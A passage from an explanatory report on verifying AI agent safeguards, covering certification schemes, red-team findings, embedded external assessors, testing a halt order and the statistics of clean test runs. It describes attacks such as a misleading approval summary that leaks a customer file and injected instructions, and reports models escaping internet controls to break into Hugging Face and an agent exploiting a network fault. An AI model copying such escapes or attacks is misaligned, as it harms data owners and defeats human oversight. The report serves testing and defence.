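If 5% of the results are wrong, a sample of 20 tests will miss the problem 36% of the time, and reducing that to 5% takes 59 tests. If only 1% are wrong, the same assurance takes about 300 tests. A sample is therefore much more likely to detect a widespread problem, such as an undocumented setting that affects a whole group of tests, than a single false result. The Common Criteria accordingly call for a sample large enough to reveal any systematic problem in the developer's testing.

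If the tests run automatically, repeating all 200 is usually easier for the evaluator than selecting some. The evaluator must still examine a sample by hand to check that the automation reports results correctly, because a script that records "passed" for tests it skipped would give the same false result to everyone who ran it.

When a result differs from the expected one, the developer can try to explain and resolve the difference. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the evaluator may have to enlarge the sample until it covers the area adequately. The developer may have to correct the product or the test, or the evaluator may write new tests. If the error is systematic, the developer corrects the problem and the evaluator draws a completely new sample. If it is sporadic, a confirmed explanation can be enough.

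The evaluator then devises further tests. These may change a detail of the developer's tests, such as the outsider's place in the list of recipients, or test the same function in another way. Most interfaces should get at least one test. The evaluator gives priority to functions that matter most for security, are complex, or received little testing from the developer. New or unusual features that feature prominently in marketing are also strong candidates.

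Common Criteria evaluators read the developer's tests before they write their own. This helps them see gaps, but it may also steer them towards the developer's way of thinking. The methodology lets evaluators concentrate on repeating the developer's tests when that set is so extensive that their own would differ only superficially. The evidence that separate teams share errors is a reason against this concession, because even an extensive set of tests can miss faults.

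### Searching for vulnerabilities and attempting penetration

After the functional tests, the evaluator looks for ways to defeat the product. At the lowest of five levels of vulnerability analysis, the evaluator searches public sources for known weaknesses. From the second level, the evaluator also studies the design documents, and from the third, the implementation, such as the source code.

The evaluator uses this material to form hypotheses about possible flaws. The methodology suggests categories of attack, including bypassing a control, tampering with it, attacking it directly and misusing it. For the email check, sending mail from a script without the email tool would be a bypass, and altering the policy file would be tampering. The evaluator ranks the hypotheses by how likely the flaw is, how strong an attacker would need to be and how much control the attacker would gain. The evaluator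 uses this ranking to prioritise penetration tests, and can add more tests if the work reveals other possible flaws.

The 2022 edition added a requirement for a list of the third-party components in the product, but its methodology did not explain how evaluators should use the list. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) now requires evaluators to consider these components, and specific outside products that the evaluated product depends on, when they search for known vulnerabilities. For an agent's governance feature, this could include the open-source libraries in the policy engine and a hosted model that classifies messages.

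No product can resist an attacker with unlimited time and money, so Common Criteria evaluators score how demanding each successful attack is by adding up points for five factors. The table gives the lowest value, the highest and one in between for each factor.

| Factor | Lowest | In between | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | Up to a day: 0 | Up to a month: 4 | Over six months: 19 |
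| Expertise | Layperson: 0 | Expert: 6 | Experts in several fields: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Sensitive: 7 | Critical: 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited: 0 | Moderate: 4 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 | Several custom-built kinds: 9 |

The total determines the levels of vulnerability analysis at which the product can still pass.

| Points for a successful attack | Attack strength needed | Levels the product can still pass |
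|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | 1 and 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | 1 to 3 |
| 20–24 | High | 1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | All five |

Suppose a proficient attacker (3 points) needs a week (1) to get an email past the recipient check, using public information, unlimited access and ordinary equipment (0 each). The attack scores 4, so the product fails at every level. Another attack takes an expert (6) a month (4) and requires sensitive knowledge of the product (7), easy access (1) and ordinary equipment (0). It scores 18, so a product would still pass at level 3 but fail at level 4.

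A product can therefore pass even if the evaluator found a successful attack. At level 3, the evaluator would report the expert's attack as a "residual vulnerability", a known weakness that takes a more capable attacker to exploit than the product has to withstand. Anyone who relies on the result needs to know the level and read the list of residual vulnerabilities.

The scores are rough, and the Common Criteria acknowledge that they are not mathematically proven and may need adjusting for a particular technology. Several weaknesses that are each hard to exploit may be easier to exploit together. The methodology also notes that freely available attack tools can reduce the expertise an attacker needs. A capable AI model could do the same, so an attack that scores 18 today could score much less later, even if the product does not change.

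The 2022 edition was the first major revision since the last revision of version 3.1 in 2017. Its list of main changes includes multi-assurance evaluation, in which different parts of a product can have different assurance requirements, and new rules for combining evaluated components. The list includes no change to the sequence of repeated tests, new tests and penetration tests.

Under the new rules, an evaluator assessing a product built on an already evaluated component doesn't have to repeat that component's functional tests. But if a security function depends on both the component and the software built on it, the evaluator must test that function on the finished product, not on a simulator. An evaluator could assess a policy engine for agents once, then test it with each host to check that the host enforces the engine's decisions.

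### Assessment and penetration testing under NIST's controls

The Common Criteria are for evaluating products, but an organisation that runs an agent also has to check its own installation, with its own settings, users and data. Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers systems in operation.

Control CA-2 requires an organisation to choose assessors, plan an assessment and regularly check whether its controls work as intended. An optional enhancement requires the assessors to be independent, meaning free of conflicts of interest in the system's development, operation or management. CA-8 requires regular penetration testing and has enhancements for independent testers and red-team exercises.

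NIST's standard baselines for federal systems scale these requirements to the harm a breach could do. Every system needs a CA-2 assessment. Systems of moderate impact or higher must use independent assessors, and high-impact systems must also undergo penetration testing by an independent team. An organisation can add controls that its baseline omits, and penetration testing would be sensible for an agent that reads email from strangers, even at low impact.

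Recurring assessments suit agents better than a single evaluation because each one tests the version running at the time. However, the organisation sets the interval itself. An annual assessment could leave a new model or tool untested for most of a year, unless the organisation also requires reassessment after every significant change.

NIST has not yet worked out in detail how the catalogue applies to agents. It is preparing "overlays", which adapt the general controls to a particular technology. On 20 October 2026, the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed the overlays for single agents and for groups of agents as proposed use cases. The latest draft on the page, an annotated outline from NIST (2026), covers predictive AI. The project was called "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems" until an executive order told federal agencies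 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". For now, organisations have to decide for themselves how to apply CA-2 and CA-8 to an agent.

### What carries over to AI agents

These schemes carry over best to the parts of a governance feature that follow fixed rules. The Common Criteria sequence can be applied almost unchanged to a policy that always gives the same decision for the same tool call. The evaluator can repeat the developer's test cases, add new ones and attack the policy, and can expect another evaluator to get the same results.

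A live agent doesn't meet that expectation, because it may act differently each time. If the developer reports one successful attack in 100 runs and the evaluator sees three, the difference could easily be due to chance. The rule about enlarging the sample after a disagreement still makes sense, but the developer and evaluator have to agree beforehand on how many runs to compare and how large a difference counts as a disagreement.

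DO-178C's pairing of normal and abnormal inputs carries over to the structured parts of a tool call. For a payment limit of $500, testers can try $500.00, $500.01, a negative amount and a missing amount. They cannot divide all possible email texts into valid and invalid ranges and test a few from each, because a small change of wording can alter what a model does. Testing email text therefore requires people or programs that search for attacks.

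Certification applies to a fixed version with specified behaviour, which is its biggest mismatch with AI agents. An agent's developer may change the prompt every week, add a tool every month and switch to a new model as soon as one appears. A hosted model's provider may also update it without notice. Under a strict reading, each change creates an unevaluated product.

Assumptions about a product's environment can also stop being true. A Common Criteria evaluator may set aside a possible vulnerability if the intended environment would prevent anyone from exploiting it. For example, the evaluator of the email check might ignore mail sent by scripts because the security target rules out running code. If a customer later lets the agent run code, that reason no longer holds, even though the email check has not changed.

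### Speed, paperwork and risk

Critics object that certification is slow and rewards developers for producing documents rather than building safe software. The standards lend this some support. The Common Criteria methodology is 471 pages long, and the corrections to the 2022 edition take up another 263. IEEE authorised work on the current edition of IEEE 1012 in May 2018, before present-day AI agents existed, and published it in August 2025. That is the time taken to write a standard rather than to certify a product, but an evaluator who has to wait years for suitable rules cannot certify quickly either.

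In a preliminary classification of DO-178C's 71 objectives for Level A software, Holloway assigned only 21 to the main argument that the software is correct. Another 36 supported confidence in that argument, and 14 provided context. Someone who complains about paperwork could therefore say that 50 of the 71 objectives don't directly concern whether the software works.

That would go too far, because the 36 objectives include measuring how much of the code the tests exercised. Software can be correct without this measurement, but nobody can tell which code the passed tests did not run. Another objective is that the developer's plans comply with the standard, which is much closer to what critics mean by paperwork.

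Holloway makes the more serious criticism that the standard gives little or no reason why each objective contributes to safety. Even people who accept the standard's good record therefore can't say which objectives produced it, so they can't say whether it will continue. The problem is greater for anyone adapting the standard to agents, because they have to choose which objectives to keep.

The usual reply to complaints about cost and delay is that the schemes scale effort to risk, as NIST's baselines, DO-178C's levels and the Common Criteria's levels of vulnerability analysis do. NASA's *SWE-141* requires independent verification only for projects in the top category, projects in the next category with a high payload-risk classification, and others that senior managers select.

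IEEE 1012 also specifies the minimum tasks for each of four integrity levels. The 2004 edition suggests choosing the level based on the consequence of an error and the likelihood of conditions that would contribute to that error.

| Likelihood of the conditions | Negligible harm | Marginal harm | Critical harm | Catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrequent | 1 | 1 | 1 or 2 | 3 |
| Occasional | 1 | 1 or 2 | 3 | 3 or 4 |
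| Probable | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 | 4 |
| Reasonable | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Here "reasonable" is the highest likelihood. An agent that only sends minutes to colleagues might cause inconvenience, which is a negligible consequence. Even if errors were probable, the agent would be at level 2 or 1, and having a colleague check the rules and tests might be enough. An agent that pays suppliers could cause a major financial loss, which IEEE calls critical. If its errors were also probable, it would be at level 4 or 3, where IEEE considers a separate testing organisation appropriate.

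Scaling answers the objection for low-risk agents, as long as the rating is correct. The rating has to reflect what the agent's tools allow it to do, not just what its owner intends. If the company gives its email agent access to the payment system, the agent moves from the left of the table towards the right, even if nobody has yet asked it to pay a bill.

Scaling testing to risk increases the burden for high-risk agents, which may change as often as other agents. A company that wants a new model in its payment agent every month can hold each release until the outside testers finish. Or it can put the payment limit in a separate component with fixed rules. The testers then examine that component thoroughly once, and after each model change they only check that every payment still passes through it.

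## How does red-teaming practice organise it for AI agents?

A red team searches for attacks without a fixed plan, but each successful attack is handled in a set order: the red team writes it up, someone else reproduces it, the developer repairs the fault, and a tester repeats the attack and checks that the repair hasn't blocked permitted work. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside organisations examine their models and safeguards from inside the companies, on terms that limit what these assessors may see and publish.

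### The life of a finding

Suppose a company lets its email agent write to suppliers if a manager approves each message. The approval screen shows the manager a summary written by the agent. A red team gets the agent to propose a message with a customer's file attached, and the summary doesn't mention the file. The manager approves the message, and the agent sends the file outside the company.

| Step | Who does it | What passes to the next person |
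|---|---|---|
| Scope and rules | The agent's owner and the red team's leader | A written agreement on the systems and attacks allowed, when to stop and whom to call |
| Access | The owner | Test accounts, an isolated copy of the agent, invented customer data and any agreed design documents |
| Attack | The red team | The trace of the successful run, with the exact versions |
| Written report | The person who found the attack | The requirement broken, the conditions needed, the effect and a script that repeats the attack |
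| Reproduction | Someone who did not find it | A new trace and a verdict: confirmed, wrong, duplicate or out of scope |
| Repair | The developer | A new version and a description of the change |
| Repetition of the attack | The person who reproduced it | Results of the original script and some variants on the new version |
| Check of permitted work | A tester working from the requirement | False blocks before and after the repair |

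The scope limits what a clean result can show. If the owner had excluded the approval screen, the red team might have reported no successful attacks while the fault remained. The report also has to state what access the team had. A team with the design documents can find deep faults sooner, but a team that starts with only the agent's email address better shows what a stranger could do.

The last two steps catch bad repairs. The developer could block every attachment, which would also stop the company's purchase orders, or block only the file used in the script, which would still let another customer's file out. A better repair would build the summary from the email call itself, so that the manager sees every recipient and attachment. The tester would then try the original attack, a different file and a file pasted into the message text, followed by ordinary supplier emails with and without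 attachments.

### Reproducing a finding

Baxevanis (2026), in *The triage is the product*, describes how the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, reproduces reported faults. Its security team runs many AI agents in parallel to look for faults in the network's software. The agents test ordinary programs rather than other AI agents, but red teams face the same problem, because a convincing report can describe a fault that does not exist. The agents found real bugs, including one that let a remote attacker crash part of Ethereum's peer-to-peer software, but most of their reports were wrong, duplicate or out of scope.

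An agent must submit each candidate finding in a fixed form that names the part of the program an attacker can reach, the property that should hold, how that property might break, and an observable sign of failure, such as a crash. The agent must also supply a self-contained program that triggers the failure in the real code. The candidate becomes a finding only when someone who did not write that program can use it to reproduce the failure.

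This rule exposes several kinds of false finding. Some crashes occur only in a version built for debugging and not in the version people use. Some demonstrations feed a function a value that no attacker could deliver, because earlier checks would reject it. In work with mathematical proofs about code, an agent may prove a statement that would be true whatever the code did. The email finding could also be false if the red team had typed the misleading summary into the approval screen and never got the agent to write one.

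Each remaining finding then gets two independent checks. One determines whether a real attacker could reach the fault in a normal configuration, and the other compares the resources the attack requires with the harm it does to the network. The checks address separate questions, but Baxevanis does not say that different people carry them out. A person makes the final decision on what is real, what is a duplicate and what to disclose.

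Baxevanis gives no acceptance rates, arguing that they would reflect the software examined more than the method. Almost no candidates held up in mature, heavily audited code, while more did in less explored code. The account's only figures on how many candidates held up come from a different project, in which an Anthropic agent produced about a thousand reports. After ranking and expert review, about 86% of the top tier held up. That percentage does not apply to all thousand reports, and "most" in the Ethereum account could mean 60% or 99%, a difference that matters to any company deciding how many reviewers to hire.

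Reproducing findings removes false ones but doesn't reveal faults that were missed. According to Baxevanis, a single agent session is bad at finding faults that appear only when individually valid steps are combined in a sequence. The foundation therefore uses agents to suggest sequences and runs them in a separate test system.

### What Microsoft learned in twelve months

Sequences of harmless-looking steps also appear in the results of Microsoft's AI Red Team. In April 2025 the team published a classification of the ways agents fail, based largely on interviews and reasoning about possible threats. After twelve months of attacking deployed agents, it published a revision in June 2026, *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, which adds seven categories.

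| New category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | A third-party component, such as a plugin or prompt template, contains instructions that change the agent's behaviour |
| Goal hijacking | The agent pursues an attacker's goal that looks like part of its task |
| Trust escalation between agents | One agent claims an identity or permission, and another accepts the claim without checking it |
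| Visual attacks on computer-use agents | An agent that operates a screen follows instructions in images or page elements that look harmless to people |
| Session context contamination | Material from early in a session biases later steps, though no single step triggers a control |
| Abuse of tool protocols and plugins | An attacker exploits the trust built into the standard connections between agents and tools |
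| Disclosure of capabilities or architecture | The agent reveals its tools, instructions or approval rules, which helps an attacker plan |

The red teamers defeated human approval steps more consistently than any other control, at what Microsoft calls "very high frequency". The company recommends splitting a combined action into its parts before asking for approval, and writing the summary from the underlying tool calls instead of the agent's own description. It also recommends using a fixed rule instead of the model's judgement to determine when the agent must ask.

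Microsoft's post does not state how many systems the team attacked, how many attempts it made or how many succeeded, and it does not define "very high". Microsoft reports that the work confirmed some of its earlier predictions and refuted others, but does not identify them. It also does not report whether the recommended changes stop attacks or how much permitted work they delay. An outside team therefore cannot reproduce the results or compare them with next year's.

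The categories are still useful for deciding what to test. Microsoft warns that testing the model alone will miss attacks on approval steps, false claims between agents and contaminated sessions. It says testers must follow whole tasks through the complete system. Most of the systems Microsoft attacked had no way to analyse behaviour across a full session. A company whose adversarial tests are all single tool calls can use these findings to decide which cases to add first.

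### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Microsoft's red team chose what to publish about its own work. An outside assessor can check such choices, but only with enough access. OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early model versions since GPT-4, and describes them as open-ended tests in which each team uses its own methods. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a nearly finished model is not enough. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, notes that serious failures can happen while a company is still using a model internally. Many risks also depend on the controls around the model, such as whether monitoring covers every place it runs. An outsider with access only to the finished model cannot test those controls.

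Apollo cites an incident from July 2026. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because it happened much earlier in development.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce (a non-profit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that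 studies the internal workings of models). All four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

| Assessor | Scope | Access | Particular terms on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with company laptops, office space and internal tools, roughly like Anthropic's own risk assessors | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, preset categories |
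| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports; OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a test of its monitors is also planned | Model versions, training records and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI's general terms |
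| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected tests | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Researchers inside OpenAI analyse the models' internals | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some |

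Payment affects the financial independence specified in IEEE's standard. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR took free use of Anthropic's models but no payment for an eleven-week assessment that ended in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI, but also relays a report that Goodfire turned down a takeover by OpenAI worth over $5 billion. Commercial arrangements are likely to grow. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*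 (2026), in which Anthropic also acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

OpenAI also keeps control over parts of the assessors' work. It must approve the staff Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant any further access they request. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions.

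OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce does not consider its access comparable to an employee's. METR's position at Anthropic is closer to what Altman promised, at least formally.

### When METR disagreed with Anthropic

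METR's work at Anthropic has already produced a disagreement with the company over the speed of its research. The disagreement did not concern a governance feature, but it illustrates what an outsider with access to private evidence can add.

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but put the gain below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but that a true factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

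Anthropic's public statement was consistent with this indicator, since 1.97 is less than two, and someone who only repeated the calculation would have confirmed the statement. METR's point was about the wording, and it could make that point only because it had read the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

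METR then made its own estimate from about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, and different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. An estimate this uncertain fits "roughly two" better than "less than two", though it does not prove Anthropic's public statement wrong.

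Other researchers cannot repeat most of this work. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, which is broader than the preset categories it described in October. METR could still state that redactions had occurred, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

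An earlier exchange resembled repeating an attack after the developer's repair, but it took place through written reviews. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, then published an updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. Both reviews list the differences between them, and METR promised another update if the final public report differed materially from what it expected.

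### Testing a 35-second halt order

Some claims about safeguards are simple enough for an assessor to reproduce almost completely. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a halt order that stops the output of a research job's models within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system behind it, which connects all research jobs that run a model and can stop or pause any of them. OpenAI built the system so that model output stops even if Control Room fails.

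The tester first has to define when the 35 seconds start and end. OpenAI counts from "a decision to intervene", which has no timestamp. The tester could instead start the clock when an operator submits the order and stop it at the last output from any model in the job. The tester should take both times from synchronised clocks, record every delay and identify the longest.

| Test | What the tester does | Expected result |
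|---|---|---|
| Positive: one job | Halts one of two identical jobs | The halted job produces nothing after 35 seconds, and the other finishes normally |
| Positive: no order | Runs ordinary jobs for a day without halting any | Every job continues |
| Positive: pause | Pauses a job and later resumes it | Output stops within 35 seconds, and the job then completes its task correctly |
| Adversarial: uncooperative program | Halts a job whose program ignores stop requests and restarts after errors | No output after 35 seconds, including from restarted copies |
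| Adversarial: large job | Halts a job with thousands of agents working at once | The last agent stops within 35 seconds |
| Adversarial: system failure | Disables Control Room in an isolated test system | All model output stops within a time limit agreed beforehand |

In the last test, stopping permitted jobs is the expected drawback of failing closed. The positive tests check that permitted jobs aren't stopped while Control Room is working.

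The difficult cases follow from how OpenAI says the system works. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the halt takes effect in the infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers do not have to build a stop function into their programs. The uncooperative program tests whether the halt works without one. The large job is realistic because OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on a mathematical problem.

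The delay arises because the system temporarily stores its permission for a job to run. If a stored permission lasted 35 seconds, halts ordered at random moments would take about 17 seconds on average, but one ordered just after a renewal would take the full 35. The tester should therefore time some orders to fall right after a renewal, because the average from a few random halts would look reassuring without testing the longest delay.

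Stopping a model's output may not stop everything the model has started. For example, a script it launched earlier could keep running. That would not contradict OpenAI's claim, which covers only model output, but a tester should record it because the script may still do harm.

The claim also does not cover the time before anyone orders a halt. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training exploited a network fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job stopped only after 2.5 hours. If most of that time was spent deciding what to do, an order that takes effect in 35 seconds would have saved little of it. In a separate test, testers could plant a harmless violation and measure the time from the forbidden action to the last output.

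No one appears to have published an outside test of the 35-second figure as of early December 2026. The announced scopes for OpenAI's four assessors cover model behaviour, internal tests, monitoring and model internals, but not the halt order. An assessor would need OpenAI's permission to start and stop jobs on its research systems, but could publish the measured delays without revealing how any model works.

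### Confidentiality and the freedom to publish

Developers give two main reasons for restricting assessors. The first is confidentiality. Anthropic argues that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of its computing power and training are commercially sensitive. It said its redactions of METR's assessment targeted information that could accelerate other developers. This is partly a safety argument, because faster progress elsewhere could make dangerous models arrive sooner. The second reason is that embedded assessment is new, so access should widen in stages. Anthropic points out that no standards yet exist for what assessors should see or how they should report. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow their six-week pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

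Cotra (2026), who works with METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that assessors should have more freedom. In Cotra's view, companies' safety claims are currently too vague for anyone to verify or refute, so assessors should form their own hypotheses, gather evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy what works, and outside scientists, who gain less from fast progress, could join the debate. Publication would also expose weak or overly friendly assessors, because readers could judge their methods.

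Cotra accepts that full openness is impossible. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods but did not include its prompts or code, so outsiders could follow the reasoning but not repeat the analysis. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argues that assessors need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

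A developer may need to redact a model's architecture or training methods, but confidentiality is a poor reason for it to choose the assessor's tests. Results such as whether a forbidden email left the company, or how long a halt took, are rarely trade secrets. Publishing an attack that still works, however, could help someone use it. Delaying publication until a fixed date would protect users while the developer repairs the fault, and outsiders could reproduce the finding afterwards. If evidence has to stay secret permanently, the developer could still let a second assessor repeat the work under the same confidentiality terms.

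Staged access is reasonable for a pilot if readers can see where the access stops. Transluce may publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, which makes it harder to mistake a narrow scope for a clean result. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to justify. OpenAI never planned to release the main model in the Hugging Face incident, so the ban covers the kind of model involved in the company's most serious known failure. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but outsiders won't be able to check how OpenAI responds.

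## How much does a reproduced pass show, and when does it expire?

A reproduced pass shows that one version of a governance feature gave the right results on one set of inputs, and that those results were not caused by the developer's machine or reporting. It also puts an upper limit on how often the feature fails on similar inputs. That limit is often higher than people expect, and it is of little use against an attacker who looks for unusual inputs. The pass expires when the agent changes.

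### The limit after a clean run

Suppose a feature fails on a share p of all the requests it will receive, and a tester draws n of them at random. As in the calculation for sampling a developer's tests under the Common Criteria, the chance that none of the n fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a value of p makes that chance smaller than 5%, a clean run lets the tester reject the value at 95% confidence. The highest value that survives is the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05:

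p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the same limit for small medical trials in which no patient has a given side effect. Drug-safety specialists call this approximation the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that seeing no cases of a side effect does not mean a drug is free of it.

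| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 18 | 15.3% |
| 36 | 8.0% |
| 72 | 4.1% |
| 144 | 2.1% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

In Microsoft's bank-support demonstration, the agent had no violations on 72 frozen prompts with the new authorisation rule. If all 72 tested forbidden behaviour, the true violation rate on such prompts could still be as high as 4.1%. But Microsoft's testing tool also generates harmless requests, which don't count towards this limit. If only 36 of the prompts tested forbidden behaviour, the limit would be 8.0%, about the same as the agent's 8% violation rate without the rule. The published percentages are consistent with either count, because 8% could be six violations in 72 prompts or three in 36.

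The limit also applies to subgroups, which matters here because the original fault affected only some of the bank's services. Even if all 72 prompts tested forbidden behaviour and were split evenly across deposits, loans, brokerage and client records, each service would have had only 18 tests and a limit of 15.3%.

None of these figures falls when an outside team reruns the same 72 prompts against the same fixed rule, because there are still only 72 different tests. If the team instead draws 72 new prompts in the same way and also finds no violation, the total is 144 and the limit falls to 2.1%.

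The 4.1% is an upper limit, not an estimate, so a bank that expects 10,000 such requests should not plan for 410 violations. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using the limit in further calculations to be cautious can backfire. They recommend combining the test result with everything else that is known, which for the bank's rule includes the code, which anyone can read.

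### When repeating a test adds information

A fixed rule always gives the same answer to the same input, so a hundred identical emails amount to one test. Testers learn more by varying the information the rule uses. The bank's rule uses the tool's name and the customer's risk tier, so a tester can try every combination. For a rule this small, that is better evidence than several hundred random prompts.

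A classifier or a language model may answer the same message differently on different runs, so repeating a message shows how often the model fails on it. Repeats do not show how many other messages would make it fail, so a tester with time for 300 runs has to divide them between new messages and repeats. Repeats can still be useful when the model's deliberate randomness is removed. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, a study of changes to working agents, point out that the way a server batches requests can also change a model's output.

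### Attackers choose their inputs and try again

The formula assumes that the tests are a random sample of the inputs the feature will receive. A company can come close to this for positive tests by drawing 299 emails at random from last month's permitted ones. If the feature lets all of them through, the false-block rate is probably below 1% for as long as the staff's email stays similar.

Attacks have no such pool to sample from. An attacker picks whichever input seems most likely to work, and can reuse a successful one against every agent with the same weakness. After 299 failed attacks, the 1% limit holds for further attacks from the same source, such as the same benchmark or red team, but not for a new attacker who tries a different approach.

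An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent chance s of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. A 2% chance per attempt becomes 64% over 50 attempts. To keep the chance over 50 attempts below 5%, the chance per attempt must be about 0.1% or less. Showing that would take roughly 2,900 tests with no successful attack.

Real attempts are rarely independent. In its September 2026 safety report on the model Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes tests by Gray Swan, whose automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. With Anthropic's detectors for planted instructions switched on, 2.05% of the attempts succeeded. If the attempts had been independent, each with that chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded in about 39 of the 40 scenarios, but it succeeded in only 18. The successes were concentrated in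 some scenarios, as they were when CAISI repeated its attacks 25 times. A report should therefore give both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which any attempt did. From the first figure alone, readers could not tell that nearly half the scenarios were vulnerable to an attacker who keeps trying.

For an attack with several steps, it also matters whether the agent loses its progress when an attempt fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses a dangerous task with four steps, where testers start an agent at each step ten times and it always fails. From this record, the paper calculates how many later attempts at single steps the agent can make while the chance of completing the whole task stays at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. The result is at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back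 to the start, but only 10 if the agent keeps the steps it has completed.

The same clean test record can give more assurance about a governance feature that ends the session after a block than about one that lets the agent carry on, provided that ending the session erases the attacker's progress. A script saved to disk, for example, would survive. Suppose an attack requires four successful steps, each with a small chance p of success, and the agent has B attempts. An agent sent back to the start after each failure needs four successes in a row, so its chance of finishing is roughly B·p⁴. An agent that keeps its progress needs four successes in any of the B attempts, so its chance is roughly (B·p)⁴/24, which grows much faster with B. The calculation also assumes that each step is no easier in real use than in the tests, which the tests do not check.

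### 60,000 cases from one generator

Programs can generate thousands of test cases, but putting a very large n into the formula for that reason is a mistake, which *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) avoids. The paper's governance feature, described in September, applies fixed rules to each proposed action and returns allow, review or deny. A prohibition overrides any permission, and an action that no rule covers goes to a person for review. Some actions also require evidence, such as an approved change ticket.

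Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested the feature on 30 sets of 2,000 generated cases. Each set came from a different seed, the number that starts a program's random choices. The cases included ordinary permitted work and seven families of attack:

- outdated evidence
- forged signatures
- official-sounding text from an unreliable source
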